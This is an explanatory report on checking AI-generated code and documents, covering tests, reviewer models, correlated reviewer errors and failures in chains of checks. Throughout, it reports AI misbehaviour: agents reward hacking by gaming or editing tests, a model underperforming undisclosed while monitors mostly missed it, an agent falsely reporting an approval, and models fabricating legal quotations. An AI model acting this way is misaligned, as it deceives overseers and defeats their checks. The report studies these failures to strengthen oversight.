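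The study is also small. Four people reviewed patches for one benchmark, and some could have recognised the human patches from years before. The models got a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback, so METR does not treat the difference as a limit on what models can do. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, so the 24-point figure may not apply to current models. METR found weak signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but that result depended on which models it included.

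### Better tests and what they cost

Three techniques make a pass mean more, and each suits a different failure.

Mutation testing runs the tests on mutants, the deliberately faulty copies that Sion and April require in their contract. The mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails. The score is more informative than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking what it did. But mutation testing can take a lot of computing. With 1,000 mutants and a test suite that takes two minutes, a full run takes about 33 hours on one machine. Somebody also has to identify and exclude the mutants that behave exactly like the original.

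A mutation tool can only alter code that exists, so no mutant represents a feature the agent forgot to write. Tests with a high mutation score can also miss subtle faults. In Sion and April's experiment, the building agent's own tests had a mutation score of 95.2% but caught only 85.1% of the faults planted for the experiment. The planted faults involved interactions, such as the one between payment keys and login sessions, that are harder to notice than a flipped comparison sign.

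Property-based testing can catch behaviour that hand-written examples omit, because a person writes a general rule and the tool generates the examples. For the payment service, the rule might be that the number of charges to each user never exceeds the number of different keys that user has sent, whatever the order of payments, retries and logins. The tool will catch the fault that the agent's own examples missed, but only if its sequences include a fresh login between a payment and its retry. It also can't check a rule that nobody wrote, and if a rule misstates the requirement, faulty code will pass or correct code will fail.

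Held-out tests work best against reward hacking, since a model can't easily tailor its code to tests it has never seen. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Making the tests visible but impossible to edit restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from changing the tests, though models could still take other shortcuts. Held-out tests also become less effective with reuse, because each time an agent learns that its code failed one and repairs the code, that test becomes a little more like a visible one.

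Someone also has to write the held-out tests from the specification, ideally without looking at the code. Sion and April gave the job to a model in a fresh conversation, which wrote some tests before seeing the program and added more afterwards. Its tests caught 95.4% of the planted faults, compared with 85.1% for the tests written by the agent that built the program. Providers charge for model use by the token, a small piece of text, and the model used a median of about 126,000 tokens per service, which is not much to spend on code that handles payments.

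The larger problem was false alarms, the rejection of correct outputs. At first, a gate that required every test to pass blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mainly because the researchers' test-running software called certain tests incorrectly and recorded them as failures. The researchers discovered this because the agent building the program objected that the tests were broken. After they corrected for it, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, even though only about 0.7% of the tests were themselves wrong.

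Even a low error rate per test can block a lot of good work. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a set of 100 contains at least one wrong test is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. A team that adds tests to catch more defects will also stop more good work, unless it has a quick way to settle disputes about individual tests. People who get used to overriding the gate will eventually override it when it has caught a real defect.

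### The case for trusting tests alone

The strongest case for relying on tests comes from people who have built their whole process around them. When McCarthy and two colleagues at StrongDM began in July 2025, they decided to write no code by hand. Their agents soon began reward hacking, finding trivial ways to satisfy narrow tests, so the team made the tests harder to game.

The team wrote scenarios, which are complete stories of a user trying to get something done, and often stored them outside the code, where the agents building the software couldn't see them. A model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, instead of a simple pass or fail. This measure suits software that contains AI models and may behave differently each time it runs.

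The team also built working imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them without hitting usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service. This is a serious advantage over human review, because the team can repeatedly simulate Slack failing to respond halfway through a request, where a person reading the code would have to imagine the result.

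Willison (2026) visited the team in October 2025. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is effective but has traditionally been expensive. Agents built the imitation of each service from its public documentation, and the team checked compatibility using popular published software for connecting to the real service. This narrows the gap between the test environment and the live one but can't close it, because an imitation built from documentation may not copy undocumented behaviour.

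Willison was also struck that the software manages user permissions, because security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. The satisfaction measure adds to that worry because it ignores how serious each failure is. If 990 of 1,000 runs would satisfy the user, the score is 99%, whether the other ten showed a badly placed button or let an employee read the payroll. A team that wants to release on such a score needs to examine the failures separately and decide which kinds would block release whatever the score.

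Willison's other objection is the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer has room for improvement. That is about $20,000 a month per engineer, and Willison says this cost would make the approach far less interesting to him. Companies with less money could use hidden scenarios without constant simulated testing.

The programmer Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many developers to care about readable code, took a similar position on 23 July 2026. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes him as saying that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Instead, he relied on tests, mutation testing, coverage measures and other constraints, and reported very high confidence in the agents' output. By October, according to Seemann, he had backed away from using these constraints. This doesn't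 necessarily mean he has returned to reading code, and Seemann warns that practices in this area change within months.

Seemann thinks an automated process for checking code only has to do better than the human one, as with self-driving cars. He sees no inherent barrier to that, though he doesn't claim it has happened yet. His first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that code was correct without reading it, but he decided this was an old programmer's reflex. People who read code also miss defects, and people who write tests forget cases without realising it. He had earlier doubted that agents should test other agents' work, because it seemed to require yet another agent to check the tests, and so on forever. He now thinks human practice has always had this problem too.

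I find no good answer to that in principle, and METR's 68% makes the human standard look lower than many engineers would assume.

However, the argument depends on comparing the number of escaped defects with and without human reading, and neither McCarthy's account nor Martin's statement includes either count. A company could collect this data by having people read a random sample of the changes that passed every test and record what they find.

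## Using other models as reviewers

A reviewing model can look for problems that no test covers and judge things that a simple program can't, such as whether an insurance summary leaves out an exclusion. But its approval is a judgement, so the person signing off needs to know how often such judgements are wrong and whether a second reviewer would be wrong about the same items.

### What one reviewer adds

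*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work. In 13 of them, the agent checked itself, prompted by instructions at the start, reminders along the way, or a gate that reopened the job when the agent tried to finish. In the other four, a separate model started in a fresh session with the task and the agent's changes. It could run the program and its own tests but couldn't edit anything, and it sent its findings back to the agent for repair. The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, tested these designs on seven coding models and always used Alibaba's inexpensive Qwen3.7-Plus as the reviewer.

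Separate review raised the average share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 3.9 to 6.6 points. Total cost, including repairs, rose by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by no more than 4% on SWE-bench Verified. The best self-checking design gained about 6 points on each benchmark, but gates that rejected the agent's first attempt at finishing added roughly 50% to 75% to the cost.

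A reviewing model can catch errors that an agent's own checks miss. In one case, an agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and the result passed the agent's own checks. The reviewing model then tested a subtraction with a negative result. Python wrote a minus sign that the COBOL record format leaves out, which broke the record. The agent reproduced the problem and fixed it.

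Adding more reviewers helped much less than adding the first. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of tasks with one reviewer, 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. The averages also include some losses. One review design, for example, lowered GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.4 points. The task sets were small (31 tasks for Terminal-Bench) and deliberately mixed in difficulty, so the percentages would probably differ in ordinary work.

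Those figures count tasks solved after repair, but for a release decision, the number of bad outputs the reviewer lets through matters more. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this using 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. Every patch had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models then reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

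The best of the nine combinations, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, about the rate in the researchers' source data, this reviewer would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%. That reduction is worth 12 cents a review, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that an accepted patch is correct.

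The 45% figure probably overstates the harm, because the stricter tests may have checked for behaviour that the original requests didn't require. A model that compared the tests with the requests judged that this was the case for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, so accepting some of those may have been the right decision. Reviewers did best where the request clearly required the tested behaviour, but there were only six such patches.

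The verdict's reliability depends heavily on the effort setting. At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, it did no recorded thinking before answering. It passed the patch in all 18, and six of those patches were wrong. If a release record contains only "AI review: passed", a reader can't tell these reviews from careful ones. Raising the effort from low to medium cost about five cents more per review and caught 11 more wrong patches, with no extra false alarms.

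### A fresh session and a full briefing

The usual advice is to run the reviewing model in a new session so that it doesn't inherit the producing model's reasoning. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Sion and April, who registered their two main hypotheses beforehand. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three services and wrote tests for them. Those tests caught 85.1% of the 46 planted faults, while the tests it wrote in a fresh session caught 95.4%. Tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote in a fresh session also caught 85.1%.

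Most of the faults were easy to catch. The builder and the fresh session caught 34 of the 46 equally often, while the fresh session did better on 11 and the builder on one. On the service for equipment loans, the fresh session had no advantage. The fresh session had a second round of tests, written after it had read the code, but this doesn't explain the whole gain, because a fresh session that read only the specification still reached 90.6%.

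The drawback of the fresh session's tests was false alarms. With the test-running software corrected, they blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, while GPT-5.5's tests blocked none. When the researchers discarded every test that a known correct program failed, the fresh session's remaining tests still blocked two programs because they required the service to accept passwords made of unencodable characters, which the specification left open.

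Sion and April could not measure how often a faulty program would get through the gate, because the builder never produced one. The planted faults show what the tests can catch, but each was a small edit to a correct program, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to notice.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found much less benefit from a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors in total. Reviews were scored out of 100, combining the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. They averaged 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the fresh reviewer could not see the original request, and this missing information could have offset a gain from independence.

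The information a reviewing model receives can matter far more than whether it starts in a fresh session. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. Some defects were omissions of decisions that the developer and the drafting agent had agreed on. A fresh reviewer that saw only the document found 62.4% of these omissions. When the same model also received the drafting conversation, still in a fresh session, it found 94.8%. For defects visible in the document itself, such as contradictions, the conversation made no real difference (87.5% with it and 88.4% without).

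Farrag also planted conflicts with requirements that appeared only in the conversation, such as a timeout of five minutes where the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The reviewer without the conversation caught one in 423 attempts. This is unsurprising because Farrag chose defects that the document alone would not reveal, but a real pipeline can create the same situation by accident. A reviewing model that receives the insurer's summary without the source document can judge whether the summary is well written and coherent, but cannot tell whether it is true.

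"Independent" should mean that the reviewer doesn't see the producing model's justification for its work. The reviewer should still see the specification, the source material and any later agreement about what the client wants. The whole conversation may contain both the agreements and the justification, so supplying it can compromise the reviewer's independence. A team could instead have someone add the agreements to the specification, which the person signing will need anyway.

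### Why nine reviewers can be worth two

Adding reviewers helps more if they miss different things. Software engineers tested whether people do this forty years ago. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and when their outputs differ, the system uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

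In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 separately written versions of one program failed independently. The engineer Ganssle reports that they ran a million automated tests on each version. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programmers came from two universities and did not communicate, yet their versions failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) explains that the programmers had tended to read ambiguous requirements in the same way and to choose similar designs. Later work found that several versions can still be more reliable than one, though not as reliable as multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

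A formula from survey statistics quantifies the loss. Suppose k reviewers each score an item, and the errors in their scores all have the same variance, v, which measures how widely the errors spread. Let r be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

If the errors are independent, the sum of the k scores has variance kv. Correlation adds rv for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of reviewers, so the total is kv + k(k − 1)rv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average score:

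v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A panel of n independent reviewers would have an average with variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine reviewers are worth nine independent votes if the correlation between them, r, is 0, but only one if r is 1. As the number of reviewers, k, grows, the number of independent votes they are worth, n, approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand reviewers are worth less than 2.5 independent ones.

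In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

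Unanimous agreement among the nine models was also weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. When all nine agreed on this task, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. A manager who sees nine approvals on a release form could therefore underestimate the risk of error.

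Kohli estimates that samples of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This result favours people, but it overstates their advantage because the human majority also defined the right answer, so any mistake most people shared counted as correct. Kohli also drew the labels from a pool rather than tracking individual annotators across items.

People often disagree about the sentence pairs, which makes them an unusual test. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 1.99 votes, and its majority was right 92.7% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly. Kohli notes that the results may differ for code review, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

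Other studies find the same pattern with other measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. Two strong reviewers may still miss fewer errors than two weak ones, because better models make fewer errors overall, but the errors that remain won't necessarily become more varied as accuracy improves.

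*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied models that grade answers against a list of criteria. On a health benchmark, three language models repeated another automated judge's wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, rather than the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's.

Running the same model again gives even less variety. In Farrag's experiment, three separate runs of the reviewer without the conversation all missed the same 43 of the 141 omitted decisions. Each run missed 37.6% of the 141, so if the misses had been independent, all three runs would have shared only about 5%, or 7 or 8 decisions. With the conversation, the same model caught those 43 omissions in 110 of 129 attempts, so the reviewer had lacked information that more runs couldn't supply. Shen and colleagues had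 Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, and it gave the same verdict every time.

### Two reviewers in the summary pipeline

The insurer's pipeline works differently from a voting panel, because either of its two reviewing models can stop a summary. A defect escapes only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for such a joint miss. If the two models miss defects at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

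joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots, and it follows from the definition of correlation.

Each of the insurer's models misses 20% of the 500 defective summaries. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the defective summaries, or 20. With a correlation of 0.4, close to the average that Kohli measured, both miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.104 of them, or 52. The other 448 go back for repair. If there are no false alarms, the first pass releases the 9,500 correct summaries and the 52 defective ones, 9,552 in all.

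| Correlation between misses | Both models miss | Escaped defects | Summaries released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20 | 9,520 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36 | 9,536 |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 52 | 9,552 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68 | 9,568 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100 | 9,600 |

The first model alone would let 100 defects through. At a correlation of 0.4, the second model catches 48 of those, although it catches 80% of defects overall, because the defects the first model misses tend to be hard for both. A claims manager who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 20 defects to escape, but 52 would. The second model is still useful because it roughly halves the number that escape.

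More accurate reviewers help, as do more varied ones. If both models caught 90% of defects with the same correlation of 0.4, the joint miss rate would be 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, and 23 defects would escape. That is nearly as good as making the two 80% reviewers fully independent, which nobody knows how to do.

The assumption of no false alarms is generous. Suppose each model wrongly flags 5% of the correct summaries, a little below the rate for Opus in the study by Shen and colleagues. Then 475 correct summaries go back for repair if both models flag the same ones, and 926 if their false alarms are independent, which is about twice the number of real defects caught. Reviewers that differ more in what they flag tend to catch more defects, but they can also send back more correct summaries.

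All of this depends on the correlation between the two models' errors, which the claims manager can't see because nobody has flagged the defects that both models miss. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give both models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors.

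The insurer could ask each reviewing model, in separate sessions, whether a policy covers flood damage and whether it excludes flood damage. However, this check can't detect consistent errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the result looks exactly like two correct answers. In three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, 8% to 37% of the claims that typical pairs of models jointly accepted were false, but the method could establish a rate of only 2% to 11%. A low count is therefore no evidence that the reviewers are independent. The method also needs pairs of claims that are opposites, so it wouldn't work for a policy that covers some kinds of flood damage and excludes others.

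### Whether the second model should come from another provider

Companies often choose a second reviewer from another provider, on the theory that models with different training make different mistakes. The evidence seems to conflict. Song found that one fresh review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 64 (42.7%). In Sion and April's experiment, the verifier from another provider caught fewer faults than the builder's own model in a fresh session. The builder's own model did better on thirteen faults, and the other provider's model did better on none.

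The two studies measured different things. Song compared pairs of reviewers, counting the faults that either one found. Sion and April compared single reviewers, so a model that caught fewer faults overall would rank lower even if it caught some that the other missed. In both studies, changing the provider also changed how good the reviewer was.

A reviewing model's capability can easily matter more than other factors, such as whether it comes from a different provider. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit either the original or its own correction as the final version. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4%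 to 82.8%. Both drafts were reviewed by a model from another provider, but Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems.

Claude solved 91.4% of the problems alone, at about half the cost of having it review GPT-5.5's drafts, so a team would have done at least as well on these problems by having Claude write the code without a review. GPT-5.5 also improved from 71.6% to 84.5% when it reviewed its own drafts, so a second look helped even without switching providers. The reviewer could damage Claude's drafts only because it was allowed to rewrite them. If a reviewer can only object, the model that produced the work can defend what is correct, as the builder did in Sion and April's study.

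A difference in the models' capability, or just in their effort, could also explain Sion and April's result. At the providers' default settings, GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens per service and Claude about 126,000. Sion and April tested one pair of models and say they can't separate the effect of the provider from that of the model's ability. Their experiment gives a good reason not to pay for another provider's model on the assumption that it will catch more. It doesn't show that such a model would add nothing as a second verifier, because they didn't report what the two verifiers caught together.

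GPT-5.4 alone found more errors than Claude alone, so some of the advantage of Song's mixed pair may come from including a better reviewer. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the gain shrank to about 4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third developer, scored no better than Claude's reviews of its own work.

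A measurement problem could also favour the mixed pair. The documents were in Korean, and a program credited findings partly by matching Korean keywords. In the run behind the headline figures, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of their findings. Song acknowledges this, and that the headline pairing was among the better possible ones. Other combinations of runs gave 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% to 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

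Direct measurements of correlation suggest that pairing models from different families or developers has a real but small benefit. In a study of 15 openly available models, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict off its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim hardly changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In Kohli's panel, pairs from different developers had an average correlation of 0.389, against about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers.

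In the insurer's pipeline, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the escaped defects from about 49 to 41. But a modest difference in ability is enough to cancel this benefit of variety. If the model from the other provider caught only 70% of defects instead of 80%, about 54 would escape even at the lower correlation.

In the study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the same Qwen model reviewed the work of both Qwen models and other developers' models. Averaged over the four review designs, the two Qwen coding models gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench and the other five gained 5.7. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen models gained 2.6 points and the others gained 6.5. This is a rough comparison because the coding models started from different levels, but it shows no consistent advantage to using a reviewer from the same developer or a different one. The study also shows that a cheap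 reviewer can be useful. Unlike Song's Gemini reviewer, this one could run the program and return a failing example, which may matter more than which developer made the reviewer.

A company choosing a second reviewer can avoid most of this argument by testing the candidates on its own work. It can run the first reviewer on outputs with known defects, then test each candidate on the defects that reviewer missed. The best second reviewer is the one that catches the most of these at a tolerable rate of false alarms, whether it is another provider's model or the same model with better information. In the insurer's example, the second model catches 48% of the defects the first one misses. That figure already reflects both how good the second model is and how much its misses overlap with the first one's.

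## How a chain of checks breaks down

A company can choose capable reviewers and still release bad work because of how it arranges the checks. It might send a reviewer a legal brief without the cases quoted in it, or let someone change the work after the last check. Each check can work as intended, so testing them one at a time won't reveal the problem.

### Reviewers without the source

In September 2025, the California Court of Appeal imposed a $10,000 penalty on a lawyer for a brief containing fabricated quotations. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, run the result through other AI platforms to look for errors, and then filed it without reading it. According to the court's opinion, *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief were fabricated.

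Most of the cases were real, which made the fabrications harder to catch. For example, the brief quoted a real case, *Schimmel v. Levin*, on when a party may ask a second time for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but the opinion never mentions summary judgment. Searching the opinion for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotation, which a program that only confirmed that each case existed would have missed. Even when a quotation is genuine, someone has to read the case to check that it supports the argument.

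The court doesn't explain why the other platforms missed so much. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025), Mixon, a managing attorney at the court writing in a personal capacity, suggests that each platform received correctly formatted citations and had no way to detect that they were false. This is plausible, though the opinion doesn't record what the lawyer asked the tools to check or whether they could look up cases. The other party's lawyers apparently missed the fabrications too, and learned of them only when the court raised the matter, according to the full opinion, reprinted in *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025).

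Adding more reviewers would probably not have helped. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), groups of models debated questions over several rounds. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting the models retrieve documents cut the share of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Enlarging the group from three models to seven made no significant difference. The models were openly available and some were small, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger ones.

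A reviewer that can open the source may still not do so. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or companies had to cooperate or negotiate. It found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents checked such claims only where the system forced them to. One agent accepted text that another had quoted from websites and, without opening any of the sites, filed its report with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so better models have not eliminated the problem.

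A review with no record of any lookup should therefore worry the person signing. A company can also plant a false quotation in a draft and see whether the chain catches it. To prevent the failure, the company can require each reviewer to provide the source passage for every quotation or figure, and have a program confirm that the passage is there. In the insurer's pipeline, a reviewing model would have to copy the sentence in the document that supports each amount in the summary.

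### Repair after the last check

In *Brooks v. Lowe's*, a federal case in Louisiana, a law clerk found errors in a draft brief, but the lawyer still filed a bad one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* quotes the judge's order of May 2026. The lawyer had Claude write the brief, and the clerk found invented quotations in it. The lawyer told Claude about the errors, trusted it to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it, although it contained more inventions. The judge fined him $1,000.

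The clerk's check worked, but the lawyer then replaced the version the clerk had checked. Repairs can easily go unchecked because they come late, when people think the checking is done.

Failed repairs can let many defects through even if most repairs succeed. Suppose the insurer's two reviewing models miss 52 of the 500 defective summaries, as they would at a correlation of 0.4, and send the other 448 back. If one repair in ten leaves a defect and the repaired summaries go out without another check, about 45 more defects escape, for a total of about 97. If the repaired summaries pass through both models again, and the models miss the same 10.4% of defects, only about 5 of those 45 escape. The second pass may catch fewer than that, since a summary rewritten to fix a problem one model flagged could be harder for that model to fault.

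This failure is easy to detect because the last edit is later than the last check. A program can also prevent it. When a check finishes, the program computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then blocks the release of any file with a different fingerprint. The lawyer in *Brooks* promised a manual equivalent, in which a person with a law degree checks every citation and quotation just before filing.

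Sion and April build a similar rule into their design for checking agents' code. The verifier may demonstrate a defect but not fix it, because a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder, with a builder's incentives. After each repair, the verifier runs all its tests on the new version, including those the old version passed. The design limits the number of rounds (to three in their experiment). Without a limit, an agent could keep changing the program until some version happened to pass. The final report lists any requirement the program still violates.

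### A fault in the checking system

The software that runs the checks, called a test harness, can itself be defective, as it was in Sion and April's experiment, where it blocked correct programs. The verifiers had written some tests to run repeatedly with different inputs, but the harness supplied none, so those tests crashed and were recorded as failures. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid.

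The model that built the room-booking service exposed the fault when it objected, and it left its code unchanged. A less confident model might have damaged a correct program trying to make it pass broken tests. A pipeline should therefore let the model that produced the work dispute a result, and show the dispute to a person. Sion and April argue that someone who can see which tests the model disputes, and why, can settle most of these cases quickly.

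An earlier sign was that the same tests also failed on the researchers' reference program, which was correct. A check that fails on every program is no evidence against any one of them. Before relying on a checking system, a team can run a known good output and a known bad one through the whole chain, and repeat this whenever the system changes. Sion and April add that the harness should reject a test it can't run instead of reporting a failure.

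A test harness that counted crashed tests as passes would let bad programs be released without anyone objecting. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal. A release report should therefore show how many tests ran as well as how many failed, because a sudden drop in the number that ran may be the only warning.

### Reviewers that inherit assumptions

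A reviewer that reads the work before forming its own view of the task may adopt the producer's misreading. This could happen with the agent that understood "one day" as a calendar day and deleted every payment key at midnight. If a comment in the code explains that interpretation, a reviewer that starts with the code may check only that the deletion happens at midnight, and not whether "one day" meant a calendar day.

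Sion and April's results suggest that a verifier notices more gaps in a specification if it reads the specification before seeing the program. They had deliberately left several points in one specification open, such as whether a payment key may be empty. A verifier that saw only the specification raised that question in three of five runs, and another of the open points in four of five. A verifier that had the program from the start raised neither, but it caught slightly more of the planted faults (93.7% against 90.6%).

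A team can get both by having the verifier write its tests from the specification and locking those tests before showing it the code. The verifier that worked this way caught the most faults and raised both questions in most runs. OpenAI's model followed the same order and never raised either, so the order helps only if the model is good at noticing such gaps. Across the experiment, verifiers working from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. A reviewer that never questions the specification may therefore have accepted the producer's reading without checking it.

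Later stages of a pipeline can also accept the output of earlier stages without checking it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which models working in sequence arrived at a confident probability, although no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

Reviewers can also pick up mistakes from each other. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, reasoning errors became less common in the second round, when the models first saw one another's answers, but errors in reaching agreement became more common. Models settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and kept a wrong framing of the question in 60% and 8%, respectively. A company can reduce this risk by collecting each reviewer's verdict before any of them sees the others, and by showing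 dissenting verdicts to whoever signs.

Even when checks are better arranged, a reviewer can still be misled, because the material under review can contain text that sways a reviewing model. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

### Approvals that cover too much

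An approval usually covers only what was checked, but the people who receive it may assume it covers more. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chess program written by a team of models. The team's checks correctly confirmed that the program compiled, but they didn't test whether it followed the rules of chess, and it broke them. Anyone who took "verified" to mean that the game was playable would have been wrong.

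A long list of passed checks can leave out something important. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, agents for a supplier and a customer settled a dispute over a service failure for $24,000. The settlement passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct, because it had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure. A manager at the supplier who saw only the ten passes would not have learned of the leak.

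Approvals can also expire or turn out not to exist. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents act on approvals that had expired. In one contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its team found no approval record where one should have been.

If an approval says only "approved", the person signing should therefore ask what the reviewer looked at. A useful approval lists the exact version reviewed, the questions the reviewer answered, the material it had, and the date the approval expires. It should also link to the underlying record, so the reader doesn't have to rely on an agent's report that the record exists.

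An objection can fail in the opposite way, by stopping nothing. In one simulated software release, the agent responsible for security marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the agent in charge of the release shipped the code anyway. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to a separation of knowledge from authority. The security agent had identified the danger but had no power to stop the release. A company can look for this failure by comparing its list of objections with its list of releases. To prevent the failure, the release system should block any release with an open objection unless a named person overrides it and gives a written reason.

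### How common these failures are

Cemri and colleagues compiled the best-known catalogue of such failures. They studied seven systems in which several models work together and sorted the failures into 14 types. The current version draws on 1,642 recorded runs and has three broad groups of failure types.

| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the system's design, including its instructions and roles | 44.2% |
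| Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% |
| Verification | 23.5% |

In the verification group, incorrect checks made up 9.1% of all failures and missing or incomplete checks 8.2%. Most of the group's other failures involved stopping too early. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group to a place where a company can add a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the joint work complete. Release decisions focus mostly on the completion criteria, but more than three quarters of the failures in the catalogue belong to the other two groups.

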